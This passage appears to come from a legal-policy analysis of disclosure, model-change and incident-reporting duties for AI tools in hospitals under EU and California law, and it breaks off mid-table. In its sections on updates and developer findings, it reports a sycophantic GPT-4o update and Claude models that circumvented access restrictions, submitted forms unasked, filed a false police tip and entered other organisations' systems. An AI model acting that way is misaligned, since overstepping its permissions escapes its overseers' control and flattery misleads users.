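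Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), another law firm's analysis, points out that the Act itself doesn't address who is responsible after someone modifies a general-purpose model, for example by fine-tuning it. The Commission's threshold for computing power applies only to duties for the model. A hospital that fine-tunes the model inside a triage tool could stay far below that threshold and still become the provider of the tool, because even a little training can change how the tool behaves.

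Academic critics object more broadly to how the Act divides duties among companies. Reed and colleagues and *Transparency as Answerability* both suggest that this also divides knowledge among them. On this view, each company is responsible for one part of the system, but the worst failures may come from how the parts interact.

It makes sense for Epic to answer for the whole product, because Epic chooses the model, writes or approves the prompt and can test the finished tool. The hospital then has one company to ask, and it would gain little from a right to question OpenAI about a prompt that OpenAI has never seen. This argument is convincing for high-risk systems, where Epic has to describe how the product performs. It fails for a drafting or summary tool, because the Act gives the hospital no right to ask the provider about accuracy.

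Article 25 of the Act deals with changing roles by moving the duties to whoever makes the important change. The Digital Omnibus strengthened Article 25 with fines and the duty to disclose known failure modes. But it added nothing to the list in Article 13, so a hospital that uses a tool as its vendor intended has no more right to information than before.

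## What must patients and other users be told?

In both the EU and California, a hospital doesn't have to tell a patient that AI drafted a reply to her, as long as a clinician has properly reviewed it. If software answers her health questions by itself, both require a notice, but neither requires it to describe the mistakes the software tends to make.

The EU requires the company that provides the product to build in this notice, while California's health law requires the clinic to give it.

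### The EU's four duties

Article 50 of the AI Act imposes four duties. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain them.

| What the AI system does | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Interacts directly with people | Provider | Design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI |
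| Generates text, images, audio or video | Provider | Put a machine-readable mark in the output and offer a way to detect it |
| Infers emotions from people's faces or voices, or sorts people by such data | Deployer | Tell the people exposed to it |
| Produces deepfakes, or text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Label the content, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it |

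A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video that could falsely appear authentic.

These duties began on 2 August 2026, except that the European Parliament and Council gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty. Companies can show that they meet the marking and labelling duties by following a voluntary code that the Commission published in June. The code generally requires several layers of marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

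Article 50 applies to AI systems, so OpenAI has duties for its own chatbot but none for a model it only supplies to Epic. The European Commission only encourages model developers to build marking into their models. Epic can use OpenAI's mark if there is one, but Epic must be able to show that the mark is good enough.

### Drafted replies and chatbots

Suppose a Dutch hospital's patient portal has a chatbot from Epic that answers questions about symptoms. Epic must make sure the chatbot tells patients it is AI no later than the start of the conversation. A line in the terms of service isn't enough, and neither is a general statement that the website uses AI. Because the chatbot gives health advice, the European Commission expects that it will probably also need to remind patients during the conversation.

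A reply drafted by AI is different because the patient is corresponding with a clinician. The guidelines exclude AI output that people have "properly reviewed and sent", but warn companies not to use the mere possibility of human review to avoid the disclosure duty.

It is unclear what counts as proper review of a message. For published text, the guidelines require the reviewer to check at least the facts, and a superficial check is not enough. If the same standard applied to messages, some hospitals might struggle to meet it. In the simulation of AI-drafted replies, many physicians sent faulty drafts unedited. They may have read those drafts carefully and still missed the errors, but a hospital would find that hard to prove.

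Epic also can't easily judge whether a clinician reviewed a draft properly, because the clinician works for the hospital. Epic could design the software to add a notice whenever someone sends a draft unchanged, or to record how long the clinician had it open. That record would give the hospital some evidence of review, although a clinician can leave a draft open without reading it.

Epic apparently has to put a hidden mark in the draft even when a clinician has reviewed it. The marking duty covers text and has no exception for human review. A narrow exception for some technical business documents doesn't cover output that leaves the organisation. In principle, a patient could therefore run her doctor's reply through a detection tool and learn that AI had helped write it.

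Marking AI-drafted text is unlikely to help many patients. A mark in the file's data can disappear when someone copies the text, and a mark based on a pattern in the word choice gets weaker as the clinician rewrites the draft. The Dutch clinicians usually kept very little of a draft. Patients would also need a reason to check for a mark.

The hospital doesn't have to label the message either, because the duty to label text covers only published text. The European Commission excludes private correspondence, even when it is written for professional purposes.

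### Decisions about a person

Patients and loan applicants have stronger rights when a high-risk system helps decide something about them. Article 26(11) requires a deployer to tell people that they are subject to such a system if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes emergency triage and personal credit scoring. An introductory paragraph of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the notice should cover the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the right to an explanation.

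That right comes from Article 86, the European Union's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*. A person can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This applies if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A patient who waited six hours because of a low triage score would probably qualify.

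But both articles leave out high-risk systems that aren't in Annex III. A sepsis model used on a ward is probably high-risk only because it is a medical device, so Article 26(11) doesn't require the hospital to tell patients about it, and Article 86 doesn't give them a right to an explanation. A missed case of sepsis could harm a patient as much as a bad triage score.

The notice duty starts on 2 December 2027, along with the other duties for Annex III systems. The date for explanations is less clear, and a court may have to decide it. In the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026 because it isn't among the delayed parts. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are delayed. A bank could therefore argue that it has no high-risk systems until December 2027 and owes nobody an explanation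 before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers could have delayed the article too.

Patients may also lose these rights when a hospital uses an older product, because the exemption for high-risk systems already on the market covers deployers as well as providers. For example, the hospital may not have to tell patients about an older triage tool. The exemption doesn't affect Article 50.

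EU data protection law already gives people a right to an explanation of some fully automated decisions. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 may add little to that right in practice. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of a woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had been used, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The duty to explain fell on the company that produced the score, so she did not have to rely on what the phone company knew.

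Article 86 is broader in one way, because it also covers decisions in which a person takes part. But people must ask the deployer for an explanation, and the deployer can explain only what it understands. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An applicant who learns that a credit score counted heavily against him can check the data behind it, but he can't easily argue that the score is unreliable for people like him, because Article 86 doesn't expressly require the bank to give error rates.

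### California's rule for clinics

California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients. If a message contains information about a patient's health, the provider must include a disclaimer that AI generated the message and clear instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and stay visible throughout an online chat.

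The law exempts messages that a licensed or certified human clinician has read and reviewed. It also exempts messages about administrative matters, such as appointments and bills. The table compares the law with the EU's rules for several kinds of message and for a triage score.

| What happens | EU AI Act | California's AB 3030 |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician reviews an AI draft about symptoms and sends it | No visible notice, but Epic must mark the draft | No notice |
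| Software answers a question about symptoms by itself | Epic must build in a notice | The clinic must add the disclaimer and contact instructions |
| Software answers a question about an appointment by itself | Epic must build in a notice | No notice |
| A receptionist reviews an AI draft about symptoms and sends it | Probably no visible notice | The clinic must add the disclaimer and contact instructions |
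| AI helps decide a patient's place in the emergency queue | The hospital must tell the patient, from December 2027 | No notice, because the score isn't a message to the patient |

The exemption for reviewed messages is sensible in principle. A doctor who has checked every sentence and agrees with it is giving her own advice, even if she didn't write the first draft. The exemption also encourages clinics to have someone review drafts. But a quick review qualifies for the same exemption as a careful one, unless a regulator decides that the quick one doesn't count as a review.

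To comply with AB 3030, a clinic also needs to know which of its messages come from AI. Suppose a health-record vendor adds a language model to a feature that automatically explains test results to patients. The clinic now needs a disclaimer on each explanation, but AB 3030 doesn't require the vendor to tell the clinic about the change. Regulators could hold the clinic responsible for omitting disclaimers it didn't know it needed.

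Hospitals can tell patients more than the law requires. Rosenbluth (2024) reported in the New York Times article *That Message From Your Doctor? It May Have Been Drafted by A.I.* that UC San Diego Health added a note to messages to explain that software had generated the text and a doctor had reviewed it.

### A duty that travels with the licence

California has also passed a law that makes the developer of an AI system responsible for what its licensees do with one feature. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), also known as Senate Bill 942, concerns hidden marks in AI-generated content. It works in four steps:

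1. The company that makes a generative AI system builds a hidden disclosure into the content the system produces.
2. If it licenses the system to another company, the contract must require that company to keep this function working.
3. If it learns that the licensee has changed the system so that the function no longer works, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours.
4. The licensee must then stop using the system.

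The marking rules cover images, video and audio, according to CalMatters, so they don't apply to a written reply to a patient. They could apply if a record vendor licensed a synthetic voice to read post-surgery instructions aloud. The hidden disclosure would have to include the voice system's maker, name and version, and when it created the recording. Neither ONC's repealed rule nor the EU's instructions for use required a vendor to give a hospital the name and version of the model inside a product.

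SB 942 matters here because its requirements extend past the company between the model developer and the user. ONC's rule and the EU's written agreements both left the companies to decide what a model developer tells a vendor. In SB 942, the legislature wrote the essential contract term itself, so a small licensee doesn't need bargaining power to get it.

A similar law could require OpenAI to make Epic pass on a model's name, version and known failures to every hospital. This would be harder to enforce than marking, because anyone with the right tool can check whether a recording carries a mark, but it takes an expert to tell whether a list of failures is complete. The failures also depend on Epic's prompts and data, so Epic would have to add its own findings. But the name and version would be easy to pass on and check.

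SB 942 also has weaknesses that a broader law would need to avoid. It covers only publicly accessible systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users, which would exclude many specialised medical products. The duty to revoke a licence depends on what the maker knows, so a maker has little reason to check on its licensees. If a vendor disables the marks, its hospital customers could lose the whole feature in four days through no fault of their own.

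The penalties are uneven too. A maker that breaks the California law can owe $5,000 per violation, while a licensee that keeps using a system after losing its licence can face a court order and have to pay legal costs.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) extended the law to other intermediaries. From 2027, large online platforms must let users see any information a file carries about its origin, and websites that offer generative systems for download must not knowingly offer ones that don't mark their content. The law will also cover makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028. The bill postponed the start of the original duties from 1 January to 2 August 2026, as the law firm Metaverse Law notes.

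The federal government may try to overturn state laws like these. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order itself didn't suspend any state law, because that would take a court or Congress.

### What a notice does to patients' trust

Without a notice, many patients couldn't tell whether a chatbot or a person had answered them. In *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, Nov and colleagues (2023) showed 392 US adults answers to patients' questions and asked whether a chatbot or a human had written each one. Participants were right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

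The notice seems to reduce patient satisfaction only slightly. Cavalier and colleagues surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System for *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (JAMA Network Open, 2025). Respondents read answers to invented messages about a medicine refill, a side effect and a possible cancer. AI wrote some of the answers and humans wrote the others, and the researchers varied what they told respondents about who had written them.

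On a five-point scale, respondents rated their satisfaction 0.30 points higher for the AI's answers than for the humans'. Telling them that AI was involved lowered satisfaction by only about 0.1 points. More than three-quarters were satisfied regardless of who wrote the answer or what the researchers had told them about it.

A hospital therefore can't easily justify withholding a notice by claiming that it would upset patients. However, people who volunteer for a hospital's advisory committee may trust it more than most patients do, and nobody in the survey was waiting for news about their own cancer. The survey also measured satisfaction, which is a poor guide to patient safety.

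Reis and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, gave 2,280 people identical medical advice, but told some it came from a doctor, others from AI, and the rest from a doctor with AI's help. People who believed AI was involved, even alongside a doctor, rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic and were less willing to follow it.

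That reaction would be useful if the advice were wrong, but a general notice doesn't help a patient tell good advice from bad. In the study of GPT-4's replies to patients, radiation oncologists judged 7.1% risky to send unedited. Suppose a hospital sent 1,000 such replies without review, and a notice led a random 5% of patients to ignore the advice. About 46 would ignore a sound reply and about four a risky one. The 5% is hypothetical, but the ratio of roughly 13 to one would be the same for any percentage.

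Patients can't reliably make up for this with their own judgement. *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar et al., 2025) found that 300 participants trusted inaccurate AI answers roughly as much as doctors' answers.

### Knowing the limits

A patient who knows that AI helped write a message still doesn't know what to watch for. For example, a patient with chest pain who saw an AI notice on a draft from Emory's tool wouldn't learn from it that the software had standing instructions to leave out precautionary emergency advice.

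Most patients have no use for a sepsis model's AUROC, and people would soon stop reading long warnings. The European Commission worries about "banner blindness", in which people overlook notices they see all the time. The hospital is usually the right audience for the model's test results, because it can change the alert threshold or switch the tool off.

A short, specific warning could help when software answers patients directly. A hospital might write, "This software sometimes makes urgent symptoms sound less serious than they are. If you feel worse, call us." AB 3030 already requires something like the second sentence, which is probably the most useful part of its notice because it gives the patient something to do. The hospital can write the first sentence only if it finds the problem in its own tests or hears about it from the vendor.

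## Who has to be told when a model changes or fails?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor US health law requires a model developer to tell a hospital that the model inside the hospital's software has changed or failed. In the EU, the platform vendor is supposed to pass this information on to the hospital, but that duty applies only to high-risk systems. Developers do notify their own customers before retiring a model, but the customer for a built-in model is usually the vendor.

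### How a product changes while the hospital does nothing

Suppose a hospital tests a tool that drafts replies to patients, likes the results and starts using it. Six months later, the drafts may be quite different even though nobody at the hospital has changed any settings.

Vendors can prevent some of these changes by fixing the model's version. Developers often offer a model under two names, a dated one that always refers to the same version and an undated one that may later refer to a newer version. OpenAI, for example, has sold GPT-5 as both "gpt-5-2025-08-07" and "gpt-5". A vendor that uses the dated name keeps the same model until OpenAI retires it.

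| What changes | Who changes it | Does fixing the version prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| An undated name starts to refer to a newer model | Model developer or cloud host | Yes |
| The version retires | Model developer or cloud host | No, it only delays the switch |
| The standing prompt, or the data sent from the record | Platform vendor | No |
| Routing, which sends some requests to a different model | Platform vendor or model developer | Only if the vendor fixes the routing too |
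| A government order removes the model | Government | No |

The hospital usually can't lock the model to one version itself. On Microsoft's cloud service, whoever set up the model there makes that choice, and that may well be the vendor. Microsoft offers three settings for standard deployments: move to a new version when it becomes the default, move only when the old version is retired, or never move, in which case the tool stops working once its version is retired.

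The last setting is probably the safest for both drafting and triage, although it sounds the worst. Clinicians will notice at once if drafts stop arriving and can write their own replies, and nurses can do triage by hand. But staff may not notice if a different model starts producing the drafts or scores.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known evidence that a model can change while keeping the same name comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. The tasks included saying whether a number was prime and counting "happy" numbers, which eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly replace the number with the sum of the squares of its digits.

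| Correct answers | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| How many happy numbers? | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |

Random variation can't explain how much GPT-4's answers changed. Between March and June, 67.6% of its answers on happy numbers changed. When the researchers repeated questions to the same version, its answers differed only 2.8% or 7.0% of the time, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

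The first version of the study tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the model hadn't become worse at mathematics and had merely switched from guessing "prime" to guessing "not prime". Chen and colleagues then added an equal number of non-primes, which produced the figures above. The critics were right about June, when GPT-4 answered "not prime" 98.7% of the time and so got about half the questions right. But the March version was doing more than guessing, because it scored 84% on the balanced test, where a model that always gives the same answer would score 50%.

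The researchers had also told the models to reason step by step. That instruction raised GPT-4's score on primes by 24.4 percentage points in March but by only 0.1 points in June, because the June version mostly did not follow it. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to four in June.

Model changes matter for hospitals because vendors write their standing prompts for a particular model. If a new version ignores one instruction, the product can get worse even though the model is just as capable. Something similar happened at Emory, where newer models wrote long drafts with unrequested advice until someone changed the prompt.

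A vendor could have avoided the June change for a while, since OpenAI offered both dated versions at the time of the study. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes more recent work by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The model's name had no date, so OpenAI could attach it to updated versions. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

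A quick test after an update may miss a serious problem. The Dutch hospital tried each version of its prompts on at least 20 old messages per category. If a new model made a dangerous mistake in 5% of drafts, a test on 20 messages would miss the problem 36% of the time (0.95^20). The hospital would need 59 messages for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such mistake.

### An update that OpenAI withdrew

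A developer may not know how an update has changed its model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in its ChatGPT app that made the model much more sycophantic. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it first had liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the standing prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

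OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it acknowledged that its release notes contained too little information. It has since promised to announce even subtle changes to the models in ChatGPT and to explain their known limitations.

A duty to disclose known failures would not have helped users on 25 April, since OpenAI didn't yet know about this one. A duty to announce every change might have helped a little, because people who know a model is new are more likely to suspect it when its answers seem strange. But the promise covers only ChatGPT, so a hospital that uses a record vendor's drafting tool depends on the vendor to announce changes.

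OpenAI reduced much of the harm in one night by changing the prompt. A record vendor can also change the prompt in its own product, and should not have to wait weeks for every hospital to agree. But a prompt change can cause problems as quickly as it can solve them, so the vendor should at least tell hospitals afterwards.

### A model that disappeared overnight

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered foreign nationals inside the US, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic concluded that it had to switch the models off for everyone.

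Anthropic gave customers an explanation but no warning. The Star's *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported that Anthropic told them it "must abruptly disable" both models and that its other models would keep working. Amazon's cloud business, which resold the models, announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions". Fortune reported that Anthropic also apologised for the disruption. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration among technology and cybersecurity companies.

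Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick rescinded the order on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Access returned on 1 July.

The damage was probably limited because the models were so new. Anthropic's retirement dates suggest that it had released them only three days before the order. The same order would be much more disruptive for a model that had run inside hospital software for a year. The vendor would have to turn its tool off or move it overnight to a model nobody had tested with the tool's prompts. If the vendor switched models, a US hospital might learn of it only if its contract required notice.

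### How much notice developers give

Retirement is the one change that developers reliably announce in advance. Their terms differ a good deal, as Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and the equivalent pages from OpenAI and Microsoft show:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft, for models on its cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice for ordinary models | 6 months | 60 days | 60 days, but the retirement date is set at launch, 18 months ahead |
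| Notice for preview models | Can be as short as 2 weeks | No separate period | 30 days |
| Stated exceptions | Safety or compliance | None | Security or compliance |
| Who gets an email | Customers actively using the model | Customers using it through Anthropic's own interface | Owners of subscriptions that use it |

Anthropic has shortened the minimum notice it gives before retiring a model. The 2024 version of its *Model Deprecations* set the minimum at six months for most models. By late 2026 the company was giving almost exactly the new minimum: it announced on 23 November that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January, 60 days later.

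OpenAI's stated notice period is longer, at six months, but on 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, three months later. In one thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained of a shutdown "without required notice".

A hospital gets none of these emails unless it has its own account. Even a vendor can miss the news. Anthropic advises companies that use its models through a cloud platform to check the dates themselves instead of relying on an email. Amazon and Google also set their own schedules for some of the Claude models they host.

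The same model can therefore have different retirement dates on different services. Microsoft retired the August 2024 version of GPT-4o from its standard service on 31 March 2026, more than nine months before OpenAI's shutdown date. It automatically moved customers on that service to GPT-5.1, which had not been available there before. Customers could test GPT-5.1 earlier on Microsoft's global service, but a hospital that has to keep patient data in one region might not have been able to test it there with real messages.

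Retirement can also make published research out of date. In the study of children's emergency visits, GPT-5-mini picked the more urgent of two cases 73% of the time. OpenAI will shut that model down on 11 December 2026 and recommends GPT-6.1 Terra instead. The replacement may well be better at triage, but neither the 73% result nor any test a hospital ran on the old model is evidence of how the replacement performs.

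### Planned changes to medical devices

US device law deals with changes more carefully than any of these terms. A manufacturer normally needs new permission from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress created a shortcut, the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

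A vendor could plan to retrain a sepsis alert every year and to release the new version only if it catches at least as many cases as the old one without raising more false alerts. The FDA recommends that the vendor use the device's labelling to tell users about the plan and the changes made under it. Congress also let the FDA require notice if the device does not work as intended under the plan. So a hospital using such a device has a reasonable chance of hearing about a change.

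The approach is harder to apply to a language model from another company. The vendor decides when to retrain its own sepsis model, but the developer decides when to retire a language model. The vendor also can't describe a replacement that doesn't exist yet. It could still specify the tests that any replacement must pass, but it is unclear whether the FDA would accept such an open-ended plan.

The FDA aims to decide ordinary clearance applications within 90 days of review time, which is longer than the 60 days' notice Anthropic gives before retiring a model. Without a plan, a vendor that learned of a retirement from Anthropic's email might have to switch off its device while it waited for clearance to use the next model. Medical device vendors therefore have a strong reason to negotiate longer notice or to use an open model that nobody can retire.

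Most drafting tools probably aren't medical devices, so none of this applies to them. ONC's rule covered more tools and required vendors to keep their tool descriptions current, but its repeal ends that duty.

### What Anthropic found in its own tests

Developers also discover failures that no update caused. In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes actions its Claude models took on real websites and servers that nobody had asked for. Some models got around access restrictions, and some submitted forms they should have left alone. Anthropic attributed most of this to "persistence", meaning that a model that can't complete a task works around the obstacle instead of stopping. It judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

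On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police web form. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police first heard of it 81 days later, when Anthropic contacted them on the Wednesday before the report came out. The website had treated the tip as spam, so it had not misled any detectives. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

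Late detection seems to be a common problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more serious cases in which models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found one of them, from January 2026, only after discovering in August that its first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed some tests with internet access. A legal deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident would not have made Anthropic look sooner.

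Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each government agency whose website was involved. Telling them was sensible, but others also have an interest. Suppose a hospital lets a vendor's scheduling assistant, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, work inside the patient record. If the assistant lacks permission to open part of the record, the hospital would want to know that the model sometimes looks for ways around such restrictions.

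The AI Act doesn't require Anthropic to tell that hospital. It might require Anthropic to tell the vendor, because the documentation for companies that build on a model must give them a good understanding of its limitations. A tendency to work around restrictions seems to be an important limitation. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice must also update their documentation when relevant facts change. But an updated document is easy to overlook, and the duty to update it doesn't extend to hospitals.

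Anthropic published the report, so any hospital could read it. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report gives no count or rate of incidents. A vendor therefore can't use it to work out how often its own product might misbehave, or whether a different model would be safer.

There are good reasons not to force developers to notify every customer of every finding. Anthropic found these cases because it searched for them, and a company that searches less will have less to report. A strict duty could therefore reward less careful companies unless the law also required a minimum amount of searching. Early warnings may also expose a weakness before anyone has fixed it, which is why Anthropic left out the names of most of the organisations involved. These concerns justify limiting the detail in a warning or delaying it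 briefly, but not leaving customers to find the warning on a website.

### Who tells whom in the EU

The AI Act imposes several duties to report problems. The table shows how they apply to a high-risk triage tool that Epic has built on an OpenAI model.

| What happens | Who must act | Whom they must tell | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool contributes to a serious incident | Hospital | Epic first, then any importer or distributor and the national authority | 26(5) |
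| The hospital suspects that following the instructions is dangerous | Hospital | Epic or the distributor, and the national authority; it must also stop using the tool | 26(5) |
| The tool is in use | Epic | Nobody, but it must collect and analyse data on performance, including data from hospitals | 72 |
| Epic has reason to think the tool breaks the Act's requirements | Epic | Distributors and, where applicable, hospitals; it must also fix, disable or withdraw the tool | 20 |
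| Epic learns of a serious incident | Epic | The national authority | 73 |
| OpenAI learns of a serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | OpenAI | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 55 |

A serious incident includes a death or serious harm to someone's health. The law firm Freshfields explains that the system can cause either one directly or indirectly. It would count, for example, if a patient deteriorated in the waiting room because a nurse trusted a low score. Epic would normally have up to 15 days to report the incident after becoming aware of it, or 10 days if someone had died.

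If the tool is also a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and device law governs the reporting of injuries. That may be better for hospitals, because EU device law requires a manufacturer to send users a safety notice when it corrects a dangerous device already in use.

Most of the reports in the table go to authorities. Of these AI Act duties, only Article 20 requires Epic to warn the hospital, and it applies when Epic has reason to think the tool breaks the Act's requirements. A new model version that performs slightly worse might not meet that test. Epic would still have to correct the accuracy figures in its instructions, but the hospital might not notice a revised page in a long document.

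Hospitals' reports may be the most valuable part of the system. If one hospital tells Epic that the tool underrates children with sepsis, Epic can check its data and warn the others. These articles don't require Epic to forward the report to OpenAI, even though the fault may be in a model that several other vendors also use.

Articles 20 and 26 start to apply with the other high-risk duties, in December 2027 or August 2028. The date for Article 73 is less clear. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the official guidance on it to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since delayed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. OpenAI's duty under Article 55 already applies. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, quotes that article's requirement to report "without undue delay" and notes that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

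The two kinds of report are handled separately. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidelines on Article 73 exclude incidents that model developers report under Article 55. An authority could therefore be investigating a triage tool while the AI Office holds a report about the model inside it. The authority and the AI Office can share information, but the hospital has no right to see either file.

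### From the model developer to the hospital

Suppose OpenAI finds that one version of a model often plays down chest pain in long messages. Nobody has been hurt, so there is no serious incident to report. OpenAI should update its documentation, and Epic may read the update.

What Epic has to do next depends on how it uses the model. If Epic uses it for emergency triage, Epic has to consider whether the tool still meets the AI Act's requirements and whether its instructions are still correct, so the hospital will probably hear something. If Epic uses it to draft replies to patients, the Act doesn't require Epic to pass the warning on, even though the clinicians who check those drafts are best placed to use it.

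OpenAI would find it hard to fulfill a duty to contact hospitals directly, because it often doesn't know which hospitals use its models or whether Epic's prompt already corrects the fault. Epic knows both, so it makes more sense to require OpenAI to warn vendors like Epic, and vendors to warn their customers. Epic could filter out the many findings that don't affect its product, so that hospitals don't get so many warnings that they ignore them all. But Epic also has a commercial reason to filter out too much.

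Hospitals could check on vendors such as Epic if developers published the known failures of each model version. A hospital could look up its version and ask the vendor about any failures that concerned it. But it would first need to know which version it has, and the AI Act doesn't expressly require Epic to disclose that, even for a triage tool.

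## Who is liable when a warning stops at the intermediary?

In the US, a supplier that warned only the intermediary may not be liable to an injured person, provided it had good reason to expect the intermediary to pass the warning on. EU rules will be stricter for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, allowing an injured patient to sue the maker of a defective component as well as the vendor of the finished product.

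The question is much older than AI. US courts worked out most of their answers in cases about medicines, chemicals and asbestos.

### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

A company that sells a prescription drug in the US generally has to warn doctors about its risks, but not patients. Lawyers call this the learned intermediary rule, and it also covers many medical devices. Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025) gives three reasons for the rule: doctors have the specialist knowledge to weigh a drug's risks and benefits, deal with patients directly, and are best placed to give them suitable advice. If the company warns the doctor adequately and the doctor doesn't tell the patient, the patient's claim is against the doctor.

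The warning to the doctor still has to be adequate. In 2024 the California Supreme Court gave patients what Winston & Strawn's *Product Liability & Mass Torts Digest* describes as a new way to prove that a poor warning harmed them. A patient can argue that the doctor would have passed on a stronger warning and that a sensible patient would then have refused the treatment, even if the doctor still recommended it.

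### Asbestos in the pipe

Outside medicine, a supplier has to do more than warn the next company in the chain. The sophisticated intermediary rule comes from section 388 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential 1965 summary of US injury law. The Supreme Court of California formally adopted the rule in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016).

William Webb, a warehouseman and truck driver, handled asbestos cement pipe in the 1970s. In 2011, doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Johns-Manville, the country's largest maker of asbestos products, had made the pipe, which carried no warning. Some of the asbestos in it was crocidolite, the most dangerous kind, supplied by a broker called Special Electric. Special Electric argued that it didn't need to warn a company that knew so much about asbestos.

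The court held that a supplier can rely on the company in the middle if it proves two things:

1. It adequately warned the buyer, or knew that the buyer was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger.
2. It actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn the people further along.

Whether the reliance was reasonable depends on how serious the danger is, how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on, and whether the supplier could have warned users itself. In an earlier California case, a maker of ski bindings had told a rental shop that the bindings didn't work safely with certain untreated boots, and explained how to recognise and treat those boots. The maker had no effective way to reach individual skiers, so it could reasonably rely on the shop to act on the warning.

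Special Electric never tried to show that it had relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. Johns-Manville knew that asbestos was dangerous, but the evidence did not establish that it knew about the particular danger of crocidolite. One of Special Electric's salespeople had also told customers that crocidolite was safer than other kinds of asbestos. The court upheld the jury's verdict, which assigned 18% of the fault to Special Electric and 49% to Johns-Manville.

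Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye agreed with the result but thought the first condition was too lenient. She argued that a supplier should have to warn its buyer unless it knows the buyer is actually aware of the danger, because warning a direct customer is so little burden. Her argument is even stronger for software, since a model developer can email every customer that uses a particular version.

### The same rules in a hospital

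Suppose Epic's drafting tool at a California hospital uses the faulty model version from the earlier example, which plays down chest pain. A patient with chest pain gets a reassuring reply, stays home and has a heart attack.

Morrison Foerster's *California Adopts the Sophisticated Intermediary Doctrine* (2016) suggests that *Webb* could apply to many kinds of component supplier. If a court applied it to a language model, OpenAI's liability would depend on what it had told Epic and what it knew about Epic's practices.

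| What OpenAI did | Its defence under *Webb* |
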